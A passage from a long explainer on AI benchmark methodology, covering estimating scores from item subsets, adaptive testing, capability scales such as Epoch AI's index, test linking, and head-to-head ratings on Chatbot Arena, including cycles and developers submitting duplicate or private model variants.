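| Regression that selects its own items (Lasso) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
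| Items and regression optimised together | 3.0 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Filling in missing answers from a few common patterns (PCA) | 3.7 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks, IRT prediction | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, blended (gp-IRT) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

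For similar targets, regression on a random sample did better than most of the more elaborate methods. Choosing the best of 10,000 samples reduced its error by only another 0.2 points. Learning how the subset relates to the full score evidently matters much more than choosing the items carefully.

For stronger targets, the same regression had about three times the error of a plain average, and quadrupling the number of items barely helped, as we'd expect if the error comes from the pool rather than from having too few answers. tinyBenchmarks was much less affected. With 50 items, its blended version had almost the same error as the plain average, so it lost its advantage but did not become badly misleading.

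### A correction that uses the pool cautiously

The last method in the table, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), uses the pool only to adjust for an unusually easy or hard sample. Evaluators fit a regression to the target's answers on the random subset, which predicts its success on an item from the reference models' success on that item. Then:

estimate = score on the subset + (average prediction for all items − average prediction for the subset)

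If the target gets 64 percent of the subset right, and the predictions average 64 percent on the subset and 68 percent over the whole benchmark, the estimate is 68 percent. If the reference models' answers don't help predict the target's answers, the correction is close to zero and the estimate is roughly the target's plain average on the subset.

Even with stronger targets, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks, but the gains were modest. With 50 items, it reduced error by an average of 12.6 percent for stronger targets and 30.4 percent for similar ones. With 200 items, the reductions were 2.3 and 12.4 percent, respectively.

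The correction also works best for targets that resemble the pool. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured similarity as agreement beyond chance. Two models that each solve 80 percent of items would both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of them by chance. If they match on 84 percent, their similarity is 0.5, because 84 is halfway between 68 and 100. Errors tended to be larger for less similar targets under nearly every method, including AIPW, but not under plain random sampling.

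*HoloCosm* (2026) uses a simpler correction, based on the reference models' average score on each item. The paper points out that this moves every target's estimate by the same amount, so it can make the estimates more accurate but can't change the ranking. AIPW fits a separate regression for each target, so it can also change the ranking.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, developed a regression that predicts better for models similar to those in the pool, but found that an AIPW-style correction worked best for stronger models. They advise against using their question subsets for models much better or worse than the pool. Their regression generally remained the best method when they held out a whole model family. Leaving a family out of the pool therefore seems to harm predictions less than leaving out a range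 of ability.

*Zipbench* (2026) found smaller losses in accuracy. With a pool of the weaker 75 percent of models, tinyBenchmarks had an average error of 3.9 points on the stronger ones, compared with 3.7 when the pool was the middle 75 percent. But the targets began right where the pool ended, whereas in the test by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, a fifth of all models ranked between the pool and the targets.

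### Choosing reference models for each target

Evaluators can try to choose reference models similar to each target. In TailoredBench, a method by Yuan and colleagues, every target first answers ten shared items. The method finds the reference models with the most similar answers, regroups the benchmark's items using only those models, and adds representative items until the target has answered 20 to 40.

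Across five benchmarks, this reduced the average error by 31.4 percent compared with the best of random sampling, Anchor Points and gp-IRT in each setting. The gains varied a lot. With 20 items on HellaSwag, the error fell from 6.0 to 2.0 points, but with 40 items on POPE, a test of errors in describing images, it rose from 3.1 to 3.2. The comparison didn't include regression on a random sample. It also used random splits, so it doesn't show how large the error is for a target stronger than every model in the pool, which may have no similar reference models to choose from.

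In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict a model's full benchmark score from its scores on other benchmarks. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model capture most of the variation. Their method predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, but the error varied about fortyfold between models, so the median is a poor guide to how far to trust a particular prediction. Models were easier to predict when the data included another model with similar results, while removing other models from the same company had no clear effect.

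Zeng and Papailiopoulos also simulated the release of 27 models, using only data on models released earlier. The median error was 9.20 points when they revealed one of the new model's scores, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Some of this improvement is automatic, because they counted each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Some models had little more than 20 scores, so revealing ten could set nearly half of a model's errors to zero.

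### Testing successive versions of one system

Benchmark prediction is easier when the target is a new version of a system that evaluators have already tested many times. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent at Meta that developers test on 519 questions, which takes about three hours. It uses 287 runs from the first four weeks as the reference pool to predict the scores of 287 later runs.

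A random sample of 200 questions predicted the full benchmark score with an average error of 1.79 points. Choosing 200 representative questions by clustering gave a larger error, at least 2.07 points. A simpler method sorted the questions by estimated difficulty, divided them into 200 groups and took the middle question from each. With gp-IRT estimation, its error was 1.40 points.

The difficulty-based subset also worked on 299 runs of five other families of agents with different tools and model configurations. Its error was 1.47 points, against 1.86 for random samples, although it wasn't more accurate for every family and subset size. It may transfer well because it uses only a rough order of difficulty from the pool. She and Lin still recommend recalibrating after major changes and periodically running the full benchmark to check the estimates.

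### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each item in light of the target's previous answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, built one called ATLAS, with item parameters estimated from more than 3,000 models:

1. ATLAS starts with an ability estimate of zero and an item of about that difficulty.
2. After each answer, it updates the estimate and finds the five unused items that would be most informative at that ability.
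3. It picks one of the five at random, so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on the same items.
4. It stops once the estimate is precise enough, after at least 30 and at most 500 items.

On HellaSwag, ATLAS used an average of 41 questions to estimate a model's percentage score with an error of 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 points for 100 random questions. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, it used 48 questions and had an error of 2.3 points, slightly worse than the 2.1 points for 100 random ones. Its main benefit is therefore a shorter test. An adaptive test by She and Lin that estimated several abilities at once improved accuracy more, with an error of 1.03 points after 200 questions.

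Adaptive testing depends heavily on difficulty estimates from the pool of calibration models. A strong model gets hard items and a weak one gets easy items, so their shares of correct answers aren't directly comparable. If the estimates are wrong for a new model, the test selects less suitable items and the score is less accurate. Li and colleagues checked this on the science test ARC by calibrating without any of the 321 models in the Mixtral family. The average error in percentage scores was 4.4 points for those models, compared with 3.2 for a random split. It was also 4.4 points for models released after the calibration data ended. These losses are moderate, but later models aren't necessarily stronger than every model in the pool, so testing on them is less demanding than testing on models known to be stronger.

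Choosing informative items doesn't always help. In *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), neither of two IRT-based selection rules reliably beat random selection at any subset size. The task was easy, though, since random subsets already reproduced the full ranking closely.

### When a random sample is safer

A plain random sample is safer when the target model may be stronger than the pool or work differently from it, and nobody can run the full benchmark to check. Its accuracy doesn't depend on which other models exist, and evaluators can calculate its margin of error in advance. Halving that margin takes four times as many items. For a model that solves 80 percent of a large benchmark, the 95 percent margin of error is about ±11 percentage points with 50 items, ±8 with 100 and ±5.5 with 200.

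In tests by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, using the safer plain average of 50 random items added about 2 points of error for similar targets (4.8 instead of 2.9 with regression) and 0.6 points for stronger ones (4.6 instead of 4.0 with AIPW). They also conclude that a random sample with twice as many items beats every other method, even for similar targets. Their average results don't support this for similar targets when samples are small, because regression with 50 items had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for a plain average of 100. The conclusion holds for stronger targets, where a plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50.

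Ranking models also requires larger samples than the shortest tests provide. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that evaluators often need as many as 250 items to rank similar models consistently, and that random samples of that size are competitive with the specialised methods. Suppose two models' scores are 3.5 points apart, and on 20 percent of items one model is right and the other is wrong. If ties count as half, a random sample of ten items ranks them correctly only about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 89 percent for a sample of 250.

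## Capability scales that join many benchmarks over time

Predicting a benchmark score is useful only while models still score differently on that benchmark. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the much later o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande. To follow progress over several years, researchers place old and new benchmarks on one scale, using models tested on both. These shared models are the reference pool, and their results determine how much harder the newer benchmark appears.

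### The equation and the fit

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat a whole benchmark much as the two-parameter model treats a single item. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

The model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D and slope α correspond to ability, difficulty and discrimination in the two-parameter model. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and every model had taken at least four of them. The fit works as follows:

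1. All capabilities and difficulties start at 0, and all slopes start at 1.
2. A least-squares program adjusts them together until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible, with a mild penalty on large values.
3. To fix the unit and the zero, the team sets WinoGrande's slope to 1 and shifts all capabilities and difficulties so that WinoGrande's difficulty is 0.

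On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67).

The method needs enough overlap between benchmarks. *Messier* (2026), which fits a Rasch model to results from many agent benchmarks, warns against treating its estimates for sparsely tested models as a global ranking.

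### A link that rests on two models

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Models N and M have scores only on a new benchmark, so their places on the scale depend on two models that have scores on both benchmarks, either S and T or S and U.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability if S and T are the link | Capability if S and U are the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
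| S | 50% | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| T | 73% | 50% | 1 | not used |
| U | 73% | 73% | not used | 1 |
| N | not taken | 73% | 2 | 1 |
| M | not taken | 88% | 3 | 1.5 |

The old benchmark puts S at 0 and T at 1. On the new one, the log-odds of their scores are −1 and 0, so the new benchmark's slope and difficulty must both be 1. That puts N at 2 and M at 3.

U is as good as T on the old benchmark but unusually good at the new one, where its log-odds are 1. Replacing T with U gives the new benchmark a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5. N's estimated capability drops to 1 and M's to 1.5, even though their answers are the same.

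N and M keep their order, but the gap between them halves. If T, N and M were the best models of three successive years, the first link would show steady progress of one unit a year. If U were the first year's best model instead of T, the second link would show no progress from the first year to the second, and half a unit from the second to the third.

With only two shared models, the new benchmark's two parameters fit both models' scores exactly, so there is no leftover error to show that U is a specialist. With 20 shared models, one specialist would stand out and have little influence, but a family of specialists could still shift the link. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If a new coding benchmark had been run mostly on Claude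 models, it would probably look too easy, and other models scored only on that benchmark would look too weak.

A shared model can also distort the link if evaluators test it under different conditions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 percent for the same LLaMA 65B model. The evaluation software caused this difference, which is about 0.6 in log-odds, while U and T in the example differ by 1.0.

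### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same equation for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It used to fit the equation by least squares, but according to its *Methodology*, it now uses a Bayesian procedure that estimates a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet always scores 130 and GPT-5 always scores 150. These two scores therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

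According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, up from 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Before fitting the index, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and known errors in the questions. It uses each model's best result across settings such as reasoning effort.

The same gain in ECI can mean very different gains on individual benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

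In September 2026, Epoch AI listed GPT-4 at 126.2 on its index, GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. The last two had almost the same uncertainty intervals, so neither was clearly ahead. By November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169, according to that day's *Epoch Brief*.

### What happens to old scores

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes these shifts as slight. We can check a few of them by converting the capability values in Ho and colleagues' paper to index points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65 in the paper, and the two are 20 points apart on the index, so 0.84 units correspond to 20 points.

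The paper's estimates convert to 125.0 for GPT-4 and 126.7 for Claude 3 Opus, compared with 126.2 and 126.5 in the September 2026 table. Its estimate for o3 converts to 146.7, compared with 146.8 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The scores agree well, especially since the fitting method has changed, but all three models are within five points of one of the two fixed models, so their scores could not have changed much.

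Rescaling can shift the scores of models far above 150 by more. Suppose new data changed only GPT-5's underlying estimate, bringing it 5 percent closer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The rescaling would keep GPT-5 at 150 and raise a model at 174 to about 176.3, even though that model's own estimate hadn't changed.

### Telling a new label from a new rate

Changing the scale's zero or unit can change the number of points gained per year, but not the ratio between two gains. In the example with S, T and U, the gap between N and M was at first equal to the gap between the two linking models, then half of it. Because this ratio changed, no choice of zero and unit could undo the difference. Epoch AI likewise treats the absolute slope of the index as meaningless but relative changes in slope as informative.

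The ratio test helps interpret one result in Ho and colleagues' paper. When they included data from before 2023, annual progress fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units. A larger unit in the new fit can explain only a little of this drop, because the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 barely changed, from 1.05 to 0.99 units. Divided by that gap, annual progress fell from 0.52 to 0.42, so most of the drop reflects a slower trend over the longer period.

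The paper's other checks found the scale fairly stable:

- Across 100 fits that left out random benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, with a 95 percent range of 0.43 to 0.64.
- Using a different benchmark to fix the zero and unit changed the estimates only slightly.
- Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line capped at 0 and 100 percent fitted the data about equally well.
- Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on those they don't, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large.

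These are good checks on the choice of benchmarks, but none of them removes a whole model family. Removing one would show how much the links depend on specialists like U.

The paper also tested whether the rate of progress had changed. In the best fit, it rose in April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio between the two rates, 1.95, doesn't depend on the unit, and it was still about 1.7 when the older data were added. A separate measure, based on how long tasks take people, showed a similar acceleration. But the method also detected accelerations in an average of 38 percent of simulated datasets that contained none, so its result is weak evidence without the other measure.

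### Linking in educational testing

Testing organisations have long had to compare results from different years. They usually repeat some questions, called common or anchor items, because each year brings new candidates. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, describe this for the Duolingo English Test. If analysts fit each period separately, its abilities θ relate to the reference scale by:

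θ on the reference scale = A·θ + B

They choose A and B so that the common items have nearly the same curves in both periods, then apply the same conversion to all other items and candidates. Another method, fixed parameter calibration, keeps the old items' difficulties and discriminations unchanged while estimating those of new items. A third method refits all the data together, as Epoch AI does.

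Linking can give results close to those of a full refit. For four quarters of Duolingo data, linked item difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from one large fit.

The main danger is drift, in which an anchor item becomes easier or harder for reasons unrelated to candidates' general ability. Suppose ten anchor items link two years, and five of them leak and become 0.6 logits easier. If the analysts match the average difficulties, they mistake the average drop of 0.3 logits in difficulty for an improvement in ability. All second-year candidates then look 0.3 logits better than they are, and all new items look 0.3 logits harder than they are.

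Jewsbury and colleagues repeatedly remove the 10% of anchors that deviate most from a provisional link. This can catch a few leaked items. But if all ten anchors had become easier by the same amount, none would stand out, and the error would remain.

Re-norming deliberately changes what the scores mean. Publishers of IQ tests periodically test a new norm group and set its average to 100. If the new group does better than the old one, the same answers earn a lower IQ. Epoch AI would do something similar if it changed the values it fixed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and its documentation leaves that possibility open.

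AI evaluators can reuse the models they test as well as the questions. In the adaptive testing study described earlier, Li and colleagues use the same models as "common persons" that answer different sets of questions.

### Fixed anchors for changing benchmark suites

In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) apply fixed parameter calibration to collections of AI benchmarks. They use a pool of reference models to estimate the first dataset's parameters and choose a small set of representative questions as anchors. When they add a dataset, they estimate its parameters while keeping the old anchors' parameters fixed, then choose anchors from it too. A later model answers only the anchors, and its results can be compared with earlier models' results without retesting the earlier models.

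Tests of this method covered six datasets with 395 models and MMLU's 57 subjects with 428 models. With 100 anchors per dataset, predictions of the full scores were off by an average of 2 to 3 percentage points, and the errors did not build up as more datasets were added. On the six datasets, the predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. Refitting everything also gave 0.94, while random questions gave 0.91. On MMLU, random questions did just as well once there were at least 25 per subject.

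The method also needs a large reference pool. On the six datasets, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable with about 100. The team added the datasets in random order, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when new models are much stronger than those used to calibrate the anchors.

Whole benchmarks can serve as anchors too. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a capability scale from 4,605 scores to measure how quickly AI prices fall after adjusting for model quality. Ten anchor benchmarks link older and newer models. Every anchor has at least ten scores on each side of July 1, 2024, and still distinguishes the later models from one another. Zhu first fitted the scale to the anchors alone, then held their parameters fixed while estimating everything else.

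This keeps new benchmarks with few test results from distorting the scale, but any fault in the anchors affects the rest of the scale. Of the nine anchors that Zhu could test, six worked differently for models released in different years, even after adjusting for capability. Newer models could have seen the questions in training, although models from different years also differ in other ways.

Removing the six suspect anchors hardly changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998. But it lowered the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices from about 59 to 32 percent when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact. With the method chosen in advance, which allows for errors in those estimates, the fall went from 40 to 29 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

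The average capability of models on sale rose by almost the same amount with the anchors (1.48 standard deviations) as without them (1.55), so these results don't show that removing the anchors changed the measured pace of capability progress. Removing them mainly changed the estimate of how much more a buyer pays for a more capable model in the same month. That estimate depends on the spacing between models, which can change a lot while their order stays almost the same.

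### Limits on development

Spacing would matter even more if developers used a capability scale to decide when to slow down. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Under his proposal, each company would commit not to cross a limit until it reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

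Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a good research tool but misses gains from reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reproduces his examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 versus 0.902) but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based only on loss would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more advanced model.

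According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A capability index captures gains that loss misses, but its values depend on who builds it. *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, says Anthropic's version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks with only a sparse link to the public data, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's version gives o3 a score of 149, about two points above Epoch AI's score, although both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

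A fixed numerical limit could therefore become stricter or looser when someone refits the scale. In the earlier example, a limit of 2.5 would stop model M if S and T formed the link, but not if S and U did. A limit would have to specify the version of the fit as well as the number to mean the same thing over time.

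## Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Many requests, such as drafting a speech, have no answer key, so evaluators can show two models' answers side by side and ask a person or a judge model which is better. The opponents then act as the reference pool, because a model's result depends partly on which models it was compared with.

### One opponent or many

The design that requires the fewest comparisons pits every target model against the same baseline model. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two automated tests that use this design, a judge model compares each target's answers with the baseline's, and the target's score is its win rate. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4-Turbo as the baseline.

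Other evaluations collect results from many different pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model one strength, s. The probability that model i beats model j is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

This is the Rasch formula with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty. Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, named after the chess statistician Arpad Elo, on which the formula becomes:

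P = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_i − R_j)/400)

A model rated 1,500 should therefore beat one rated 1,400 with probability 1 / (1 + 10^−0.25), or 64 percent.

Chess organisations update ratings after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. With a step size of 32, the model rated 1,500 would lose about 20 points if it lost that match. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, originally updated its ratings this way. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS announced a switch to fitting all votes at once, which gave much more stable ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that game-by-game ratings never converge to the true strengths, while a fit to all the data does, provided true strengths exist.

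### When the choice of opponents should not matter

If one strength per model explains the results of every pair, the estimated strengths are the same for any set of opponents, apart from noise and a constant added to all of them. Comparing the models with a single baseline also gives the same order, whichever baseline is used.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings can match all head-to-head win rates if and only if, for any three models, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 70 percent of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, so the condition requires A to beat C at odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 percent of the time. If A actually beats C only 75 percent of the time, the order of the models is still clear, but the gap between A and C is about 294 Elo points when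 calculated from their matches against B and 191 when calculated from their direct matches.

In a worse case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 percent of the time. Every model then has an average win rate of 50 percent. The table shows what happens when someone adds an exact copy of B to the comparison.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against the copy of B | Against C | Average before | Average after |
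|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 70% | 30% | 50% | 56.7% |
| B | 30% | – | 50% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Copy of B | 30% | 50% | – | 70% | – | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 30% | – | 50% | 43.3% |

A now leads and C is last, although no model changed. Adding the copy of B raises A's average because A beats B, and lowers C's because C loses to B. B's own average stays the same. With ten Bs in the pool, A would average 66 percent and C 34 percent.

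A Bradley-Terry fit doesn't prevent this. With equally many matches per pair, it puts A about 35 Elo points above B and C about 35 points below B. It therefore predicts that A will beat C 60 percent of the time, but C wins 70 percent of their matches. Using a fixed baseline doesn't help either, because C ranks first when the baseline is A, A ranks first when it is B, and B ranks first when it is C.

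Such a cycle can arise even when judges are consistent and agree on every request. Suppose a third of requests are about code, where A is best and C worst, a third are about law, where B is best and A worst, and a third are for poems, where C is best and B worst. A then beats B on two thirds of requests (code and poems), B beats C on two thirds (code and law), and C beats A on two thirds (law and poems).

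Real systems can form cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at results from three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network beat one that relied on its policy network in 70 percent of games. The policy version won all its recorded games against Zen, the third program, but Zen beat the value version in 60 percent of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

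### How consistent model judges are

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on AlpacaEval's requests. For several groups of three models, they counted how often the judge's three preferences on a single request contradicted each other. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were contradictory on 4 to 8 percent of requests, most often when the three models were similarly good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's were contradictory on 21 to 23 percent, whichever models it compared. Both judges are now old, so these rates may not apply to newer judges.

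Part of the cause was position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions by 17 to 44 percent compared with a random order. Giving the judge a checklist helped slightly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more contradictions, as did letting it declare ties.

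The contradictions mostly averaged out over many requests. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no complete cycle in the overall win rates when they used both orders, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half their comparisons with the other, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus. Instead, GPT-4o beat it 68 percent of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 72 percent.

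Departures of this size can change the ranks of similar models. The team ranked the 20 models 20 times, using a different one as the baseline each time. Only 20 percent of models kept the same rank throughout, and an average of 61 percent kept their rank from one baseline to another. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because a swap between two neighbours counts as two changed ranks, and some near ties would reverse by chance even with a perfectly consistent judge.

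As a remedy, Xu and colleagues had every model play every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. After an adjustment for answer length, Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 0.821 to 0.863. With 20 models, this modest gain means that four more of the 190 pairs are in the same order as in the human ranking. A full tournament requires many comparisons, so they developed a version that matches a new model mainly with opponents of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 100 models, a new model then needs about seven opponents instead of 99, and the results are nearly the same.

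A balanced tournament makes the ratings easier to interpret. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), a Bradley-Terry fit to complete, balanced data recovers the part of the results that differences in strength can explain, even when there are cycles. But the strengths still describe performance against that pool, as in the example with the copied model, which was also a balanced tournament.

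### Sampling and retirement in a public arena

Developers submit models to a public arena when they like, and the operators decide how often each one appears and when to retire it, so nobody chooses a balanced pool. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

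"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's battles, while the highest rate for Reka was 3.3 percent. If a single strength score per model determined its chances of winning, these unequal rates would only make some ratings more precise than others. But if A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, facing one opponent more often changes a model's rating much as adding copies of that opponent would. Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time and C 30 percent of the time. If 90 percent of A's matches were against B and 10 percent against C, A would win 66 percent overall.

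Retirement can have a similar effect when users' requests change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with the mix shifting from the first kind to the second. Model B beat model D 90 percent of the time on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. B's record against D therefore gets worse as the mix shifts, unless D retires halfway and the two are no longer compared. Retiring D left B and C too high in the final ranking and A and D too low. The win rates were invented, so the result shows that retirement can matter, but not how much it did on the real leaderboard. The researchers counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing there, compared with 47 on the official list of retired models.

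The operators, now a company called Arena, have since changed several of these practices. In July 2025, Arena began weighting battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of retired models and says the weighting keeps scores unbiased however the pairs are sampled.

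The weighting corrects for unequal sampling but not for copies. In the example, A gained from the second B even though every pair counted equally. Near-copies are common on the leaderboard because developers release the same model with different settings. In July 2026, for instance, Arena added Claude Opus 5 at its "high" and "max" settings as separate entries.

Arena also found a family effect in human votes. When it turned an ordinary chat into a battle partway through, a model had an advantage if one of the same organisation's models had written the earlier replies. Since May 2026, Arena's Bradley-Terry fit has included a term that corrects for this.

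### Duplicate entries as extra chances

A copy can also help its developer by chance. Ratings are noisy, so the higher-rated of two identical entries will usually be rated too high. Singh and colleagues tested this by secretly submitting the same Cohere model twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. They did, and the two scores are not evidence that Arena treated the entries differently. But a developer who can publish the better score and hide the other still benefits from the noise. With margins of that size, the better score from two identical entries is about 6 points too high on average, and the best score from ten is about 16 points too high.

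The arena let developers test unreleased models privately. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Their estimates of how much private testing raises a rating are less reliable than that count. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it shrank towards zero as new votes came in.

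The two sides are partly measuring different things. If a developer's variants really differ in quality, picking the best one isn't an error, because users get that model. Only the part of its score advantage that comes from luck is an error, and fresh votes remove it. Arena still lets developers test any number of private variants, subject to capacity. Since September 2025, it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release.

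Small gains can change ranks when models have similar scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated duplicate entries using Arena's published scores. On some leaderboards, including those for coding and expert questions, entering one extra copy of certain models raised their best-placed copy by about eight places on average. An alternative scoring rule reduced the incentive to enter copies, although some models still benefited on the leaderboards where copying had helped most.

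### Combining preferences with fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark has no opponents, so it could make ratings less dependent on the pool. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, fit both kinds of data together. Each of 18 models gets one ability per subject area, and each question gets a difficulty and a discrimination, as in the two-parameter model. For open-ended requests, the formula first gives each model a probability of success, p. The probability that model i's answer is preferred to model j's is then:

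P = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(p_i − p_j))

The fit estimates γ (gamma), which defaults to 4. At that value, a model with a success probability of 0.8 should be preferred to one with a probability of 0.4 about 83 percent of the time.

The preferences come from a reward model, a type of judge model that scores each answer, not from raw arena votes. The team had trained the reward model on more than five million human comparisons. The table shows rank correlations between the resulting rankings.

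| Subject area | Benchmark ranking and preference ranking | DualEval and benchmark ranking | DualEval and preference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Other specialist knowledge | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The joint ranking is a compromise that agrees fairly well with both sources, but a simple average of the two rankings might do that too, and the team didn't test one. In mathematics, the joint ranking also matched Arena's public leaderboard less closely than the ranking from preferences alone, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.86.

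The clearest advantage of the joint rankings is that they change less when the judge changes. When the team replaced its reward model with a weaker public one, the old and new joint rankings had correlations of 0.84 to 0.99, compared with 0.35 to 0.62 for rankings based on preferences alone. Much of this stability comes from fitting both joint rankings to the same benchmark answers. On everyday requests, which had no benchmarks, the correlation was 0.25.

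DualEval doesn't solve the problem of cycles, because the model with higher ability is always expected to win. All 18 models answered every question, which rules out unequal sampling. But how informative a question is still depends on the models in the pool, and the team recommends recalibrating as models improve.

### Ratings that ignore copies

Balduzzi and colleagues designed a rating that exact copies can't change. Their method, Nash averaging, imagines a game in which two players each choose a mix of models and try to beat the other's mix:

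1. Convert each pair's win rate to log-odds. A 70 percent win rate becomes 0.85, 30 percent becomes −0.85 and 50 percent becomes 0.
2. Find a mix that no model beats on average. If several mixes qualify, choose the most even one.
3. Rate each model by its average log-odds against that mix.

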